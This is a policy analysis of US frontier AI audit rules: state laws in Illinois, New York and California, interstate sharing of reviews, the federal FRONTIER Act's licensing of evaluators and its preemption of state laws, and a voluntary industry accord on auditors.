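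The firm's qualifications are a bigger obstacle. It would need to satisfy Illinois's test of competence, win accreditation in New York, register in California and perhaps obtain designation as an IVO. Combining the audits may even trigger the duty to register in California, because SB 813 defines a covered audit as an audit of the controls needed to comply with "state law", which presumably means California's. A firm that audited the developer for Illinois alone might not have to register, but a firm that also audited compliance with SB 53 would. If few firms hold all the qualifications, the developer will have fewer firms to shop among, but the states will also have fewer independent opinions.

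The states' rules conflict most directly on confidentiality. In Illinois, the developer may restrict the auditor's note-taking and forbid it to keep or remove documents. In California, when the agency decides whether to suspend an IVO, the grounds it must consider include failure to keep adequate documentation. The auditor could probably satisfy both states by leaving its working papers in a room at the developer's offices, where regulators could read them with the developer's permission. New York officials could read the full report while Illinois officials saw only the redacted one, and the bill has no provision for New York to share its copy.

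Even if one report met every requirement, none of the three states would be bound by another's conclusions about it. Illinois lets a developer comply by following a federal law that includes independent audits and that the state has designated as equivalent. It has no such provision for other states' laws, and the Act's duties apply in addition to those under other laws. One firm could therefore write a single report for all three states, but each attorney general could judge it differently. Illinois could extend its federal clause to states with equivalent audits, and New York could add a matching clause to its bill before passing it.

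Sharing one audit between Illinois and New York would save a developer little money. Even at the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for the most limited kind of audit, the saving would be only 0.12% of the lowest revenue that brings a company under these laws. The greater benefit would be that scarce auditors would not have to check the same framework twice.

### How states already share reviews

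State governments share security reviews of cloud services through GovRAMP, a nonprofit called StateRAMP until 2025. It follows FedRAMP's method, using the same NIST catalogue of controls and kind of outside assessors. A vendor pays for one assessment, GovRAMP's staff review it, and participating governments can read the security package and later monitoring reports. A vendor without a government sponsor can ask a committee of state and local officials to approve its service, which avoids the free-rider problem that slowed FedRAMP.

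Participation is voluntary. Some governments write GovRAMP into their contracts, while others accept it only as evidence and also send the vendor their own questionnaire.

Texas has its own scheme, TX-RAMP, because a 2021 state law requires its agencies and public universities to use certified cloud services. The state's information technology department certifies services at two levels, depending on how sensitive the data is and how much harm a failure would do. It also accepts a FedRAMP or GovRAMP authorization in place of its own assessment, though the vendor must still apply to Texas. Illinois could offer New York roughly the same arrangement. It is easier for cloud security because all three schemes start from the NIST catalogue, while states have no equivalent catalogue for auditing a frontier framework.

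Financial regulators have gone further and share examiners. Companies that transfer money need a licence in nearly every state, and large ones used to face many separate state examinations. In 2020 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the regulators' umbrella group, began "One Company, One Exam", a programme covering 78 of the largest payment companies, each of which operated in at least 40 states. A team of examiners from several states examines each company once and writes a single report for all those states. More than half the states, including Illinois, have also adopted at least part of a model law that makes their requirements more alike and encourages joint supervision.

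The states share the evidence, but a payment company still needs a licence from each state, and each regulator can still investigate a complaint or impose its own penalty. The examiners work for the regulators, so the company can't replace a strict team with a milder one, which is a clear advantage over the Illinois audit.

States could review frontier AI audits jointly without hiring many experts. Officials from Illinois and New York could question the auditor together, read the working papers and agree on what to ask for next year. They would need legal authority to exchange confidential documents, which money-transfer regulators already have. They would also need staff who can tell a careful AI audit from a careless one, and such people are scarcer than those who can check a payment company's reserves.

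### Whether one state's rule becomes the national rule

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois have effectively set a national compliance standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see the Illinois Act as an addition to an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. Both views can be right, since the three frontier laws are nearly uniform but the states' other AI laws vary more.

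Critics of state regulation worry that a single state can govern the whole country, and for frontier audits this is largely true. A developer has one framework and one set of safety staff, so if it keeps better records for its Illinois auditor, the change applies in every state. Fewer than 4% of Americans live in Illinois, and the rest had no vote on its law.

The effect is weaker for products that a company can vary by state. New York City's audit law for hiring tools has not become a national rule, partly because employers elsewhere can use the same tools without publishing an audit. The effect is also less troubling when the rule requires disclosure. The Illinois Act doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model in Texas, and Texans can read the published report for free.

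Defenders of state laws reply that states learn from one another's differences, and states do copy one another. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois borrowed many of its core duties from California and New York. DLA Piper found that where those two states differed, Illinois generally took the stronger version, such as California's protection for whistleblowers and New York's $3 million maximum penalty for repeat violations. Illinois also requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, as New York does, while California allows 15 days.

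Illinois could not have learned much about how well the California and New York rules work, because California's law had been in force for six months when Illinois acted and New York's had not yet taken effect. Choosing the stricter clause each time is a sensible way to write a law without evidence, but it tends to make the rules stricter whether or not that improves them.

The audit rules offer a better chance to learn, because the states differ on them. If New York passes its bill, its officials will be able to compare full reports with the redacted ones that Illinois developers publish, and see what the redactions hid. Both states could also check whether accredited verifiers find more than the firms that developers choose freely. But New York's accreditation rules would be due by July 2028, only six months after the Illinois audits begin, so the office might have to write them before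 it had seen more than one or two reports.

Uniform rules can also repeat the same mistake in every state. All three states use a threshold of 10^26 calculations, so a developer that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power could escape the main duties in all of them. If one state had defined frontier models by what they can do, its auditors might have caught such a model.

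## Federal licensing of evaluators and the limits on state law

A federal law could set the threshold for every state and decide who audits frontier developers and how. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to do this in the House on 23 July 2026, with four co-sponsors from both parties. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), they want a uniform national standard instead of differing state rules. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a Commerce Department official would license IVOs to assess the largest companies, and states would lose much of their power to require such audits.

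LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science Committee. Whitford (2026), in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*, reports that Trahan pressed Energy and Commerce to take it up in September, calling current federal oversight "ad hoc, opaque and blunt". Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless both chambers pass this one by early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then hold both chambers (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so Trahan's party would control the committee's agenda.

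### Who would owe what

The bill sorts developers into tiers, and a company in a higher tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it. The financial thresholds cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
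| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish a framework for catastrophic risk; hire a third party for a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

The yearly compliance audit closely follows the Illinois one. The auditor, who needs no licence, checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework.

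An IVO must judge whether the framework, the safeguards and the company's monitoring are good enough to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. If the IVO accepts that the model will bring $50 billion in benefits, the model could pass. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against harms, but both usually fall on the patient who takes the drug, while most victims of an AI disaster might never have used the model. The bill gives no method for counting the benefits, so a developer could use an optimistic sales forecast to argue for weaker safeguards.

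The IVO sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will fix, and the IVO has seven more days to give its opinion on whether those fixes are enough. If the IVO concludes that new information or a change to a model invalidates an earlier finding, it must file a supplemental report within seven days. This would do much to solve the problem of a vendor replacing its model a week after passing, provided the IVO knows about the change.

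An IVO that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, followed by renewable 90-day final orders. These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk.

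### How an evaluator would lose its licence

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license evaluators. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it will keep them current, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

Different IVOs could therefore use different methods. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, defends this as more flexible than writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which also sponsored California's law on IVOs, favours competition between verifiers because it lets them improve their methods. Developers could still choose the IVO with the least demanding plan, so it matters a great deal when the government revokes a licence.

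The Under Secretary's rules would have to require revocation on any of these findings:

1. The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
2. The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
3. A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
4. Models that it verified fail, or have failed, to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation.
5. Advances in technology have made its methods obsolete.
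6. It has failed to comply with its other duties under the bill.

The rule about failed models discourages leniency the most because it is based on results. An IVO can escape it only by showing that it had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the model failed because the developer didn't carry out that remedy.

Suppose an IVO verifies a model, and government testers later discover that the model gives amateurs effective help with a cyberweapon. The Under Secretary concludes that the model's risks outweigh its benefits. The IVO keeps its licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended an effective fix that the developer ignored. The bill has no defence of reasonable care and doesn't require that anyone was hurt, so the IVO loses its licence if it missed the weakness, or if it recommended a filter that the developer installed but that proved too weak.

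This is a good counterweight to letting developers choose their auditors. An auditor that softens a report to keep one developer's fee would risk its whole frontier business. But the threat works only if somebody discovers the failure, and the disasters the bill addresses are rare. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, much as engineering colleges rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat. However, the bill doesn't require these assessments, and an official with a small staff might order few.

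If an IVO would lose its licence for any flaw it failed to mention, it has a reason to list every weakness it can imagine, and readers may struggle to pick out the serious ones. It might also refuse to work for the riskiest developers.

Revocation would be hardest when evaluators are scarce. If only three IVOs held licences, revoking one licence could leave a developer with nobody to assess it, and the Under Secretary might look for reasons not to act. FedRAMP faced similar pressure when it reviewed GCC High. The bill addresses some of this by calling for a yearly GAO report on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

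Losing its licence would be nearly the only sanction an IVO faced, because the bill would shield it from most lawsuits. It would be immune from suits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Victims would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed its duties under the bill could not be found to have committed it. Businesses that lost only property could not sue the IVO. The immunity would let small nonprofits take on work that could otherwise bankrupt them. The bill forbids IVOs to knowingly make material misstatements but sets no fine for doing so.

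### What states could still do

The FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, some state laws on AI. It would forbid states to adopt or enforce rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits or verification of how developers handle those risks, and reports of safety incidents. The prohibition would have no end date.

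The bill expressly leaves states free to:

- enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, such as the law of negligence or fraud;
- regulate organisations and people that use AI, through consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal or privacy law, as long as this puts no duties on developers about how they build, test or release models;
- protect minors from harm by AI, for example with age checks and parental controls;
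- set conditions on the AI that state governments buy or use.

A state could therefore require the hospital to test its note summaries, or the employer to audit its recruiting tool for bias. Illinois could refuse to buy a model from a developer that would not accept a second audit. Texas could keep its security certification for the cloud services its agencies buy.

States could also still regulate subjects that the ban doesn't mention. California's rules for people who sell AI audits would probably survive, because they impose duties on auditors and not on developers. Whistleblower protections would probably survive too. Read literally, the ban would even let a state prohibit the release of models that can help build a biological weapon, since such a law requires no disclosure, audit or incident report. But the state couldn't require an audit to find out which models the prohibition covers.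 Developers would surely contest this literal reading in court.

The word "new" creates the biggest uncertainty. If it means obligations that a state adds after the bill becomes law, the Illinois audit requirement survives, because Illinois enacted it in July 2026. If it means obligations beyond those in the federal bill, states could probably keep rules that repeat the federal ones, but New York could not require its verifier to judge matters that the federal audit leaves out. The ban on enforcing laws, as well as adopting them, suggests that Congress would intend to cover existing laws too. The drafters could define the word in one sentence, which could prevent years of litigation.

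Under the federal system, state attorneys general who opt in would receive incident reports, developers' summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and the results of audits and IVO assessments. It is unclear whether they would get the full IVO assessments, because one clause gives them the reports that IVOs submit, while another has the developer send them a redacted copy. An attorney general who thought a redaction in an IVO assessment was too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review it.

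States could also sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold, so a Justice Department that wanted to protect a developer could file its own suit and settle it for a small amount.

The ban on state rules has no delayed start, but the federal duties do. Developers would have a year to arrange the first compliance audit. IVO assessments would not begin until a year after the Under Secretary licensed an IVO with the capacity to take on work, so they would never begin if no qualified firm applied.

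### The June draft

The bill grew out of a much broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft also covered workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards. Under the draft, the head of CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests advanced models, would have licensed the IVOs, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

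*A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes audits twice a year and a liability shield for the auditors. The draft applied these duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill limits licensed assessments to companies with $5 billion in revenue over three years.

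The draft's bar on state laws was wider but temporary. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, for three years, states could not have enforced laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* says that laws on what happens "upon or after the deployment" of a model would have remained. DLA Piper thought that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois could be preempted, while the Washington Examiner expected them to remain in force.

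Opponents came from several directions:

- Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter".
- A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
- LawAI, a legal research institute, considered the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted a narrower bar on state laws and stronger federal powers.
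- The White House had been sceptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

The administration wanted fewer state laws for its own reasons, but its effort to override them had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

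The sponsors narrowed the bar over the next seven weeks and won some support. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier audits, praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The consumer group Public Knowledge also backed the bill. The bill's bar covers fewer subjects than the draft's, but it would last until Congress repealed it, whereas the draft's would have expired after three years.

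Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. That omission matters particularly for audits, because an auditor sees what the company shows it, and an employee may be the only person who knows about a model the company left out. The June draft had a section on whistleblowers, so the sponsors could easily restore one.

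### Models below the threshold

The bill defines a frontier model entirely by the computing power used to train it. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, so a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations could be among the most capable on the market and still fall below the 10^26 threshold. Its developer would count as a frontier developer if it had begun training another model above the threshold. But the framework, the pre-release reports and the IVO's assessments all concern frontier models, so the company could release this model without any of them.

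The bill closes one loophole by counting later training as well as the original run. If the developer of that model added 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would be covered. An emergency order would also apply to smaller models that a developer derived from a model named in the order. Neither rule addresses models that are powerful because their developers found a more efficient way to train them.

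The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but never lower it, even though it also tells the official to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. If developers needed only a third as much computing power each year as the year before to reach the same ability, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take about 7 × 10^25 next year. The law would no longer cover it, even though it would be just as dangerous.

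The spending tests already exempt start-ups from the audits, so David Sacks' objection that a low threshold would eventually cover them has little force here. Congress could drop the computing test for any company that has spent $10 billion on AI, or let the Under Secretary lower it for such companies, without affecting start-ups.

The bar on state laws makes the gap worse because it protects every AI developer, including those below the federal threshold. Illinois also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, but it can amend its law. Under the FRONTIER Act, probably neither a state nor the Under Secretary could require outside audits of a dangerous model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations.

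### The voluntary route

The Trump administration has meanwhile asked companies to cooperate without a law. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order that asks some developers to give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release, according to The Daily Signal. But the same month, the administration's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to some of its advanced AI, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

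A testing framework followed on 4 August, after a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The framework lets the government review frontier models, but the government didn't publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports complaints from companies outside that group. The complaints are reasonable, since a laboratory can't prepare for tests it hasn't seen. Hospitals and state regulators also can't rely on a review without knowing what the reviewers examined.

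On 29 September President Trump and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, announced a voluntary accord with leading AI companies. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes his prediction that the companies would be "policing each other". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the companies would conduct internal risk reviews and bring in external auditors. The accord's scope and enforcement were unclear.

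The companies agreed on dates at a later meeting, and the White House published them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December, each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

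The published commitments leave out nearly everything that would let someone rely on the audits:

- They don't specify who qualifies as an auditor. An accounting firm with no AI specialists might do, and so might an evaluator that already works for the company.
- They set no standard. One auditor could test a model for dangerous abilities while another checks only that the new safety team exists.
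- They name no reader. A company could give the report to its board and nobody else.
- They give no date for finishing the work and no consequence for a bad result.

The companies may fill some of these gaps well. OpenAI, for example, already has agreements with METR and three other assessors, so it could meet the deadline with evaluators who know the subject. But a competitor could meet it with a much weaker contract, and the White House could accurately report that both had complied.

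### Three ways to arrange the audits

Congress could pass the FRONTIER Act with its bar on state audits, or pass only the licensing system and let states keep their own audits. If it does neither, the auditors chosen under the accord will work alongside whatever the states require.

| | Federal licence replaces state audits | Federal licence beside state audits | Company-chosen auditors under the accord |
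|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | At least two IVO reports and one compliance audit a year for a very large developer | The same, plus state audits unless states accept the federal one | One auditor with no set schedule, plus state audits |
| Rigour | IVOs judge whether safeguards are adequate, but only for models above 10^26 operations | The same, and states could cover models that the federal law misses | Depends on each contract |
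| Capture | Developers choose among licensed IVOs, and one official controls the licences | The same, but states get evidence from another auditor | Developers choose anyone, and nobody checks the auditor |

The bar on state audits would save less than its supporters suggest. Illinois already lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law with independent audits, so it could accept the federal audit without preemption. If it refused, a separate $1 million audit would add about 0.03% to the spending of a very large developer, which spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI. The demand on scarce auditors is a better reason to avoid repetition, but the bill itself creates some. A very large developer would need a yearly auditor to check whether it follows its framework, and an IVO that must also judge this. One firm could probably do both jobs, unless the Under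 Secretary's conflict-of-interest rules forbade it.

The licensing system is clearly more rigorous than the accord, and in one respect more rigorous than the state laws, because an IVO assesses whether a company's safeguards are good enough, not just whether the company kept its promises. State audits conducted alongside it would add the most where they assessed something different.

The risk of capture is the strongest reason to keep the states involved. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who would write the licensing rules, approve the IVOs and decide whether to revoke a licence. An administration friendly to one developer could weaken every federal assessment through that one appointment. If states could still require audits, a critical report from Illinois might contradict a lenient federal finding, and journalists and legislators could ask why. The accord gives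 no single official this much power, but only because the companies already control the choice of evaluator.

Supporters of preemption have a political argument as well as a practical one. Suhas Subramanyan, a Democratic co-sponsor, called the bill imperfect but said the country needs one that can pass, and the bill offers developers a single national standard in return for licensed assessments. If the bill needs preemption to pass, Congress could still narrow it by barring a state from auditing a developer's models only where a federally licensed IVO has assessed the same models within the past year. That would prevent most of the duplication, and states could still act on models below the threshold and during any delay in licensing the first IVO.
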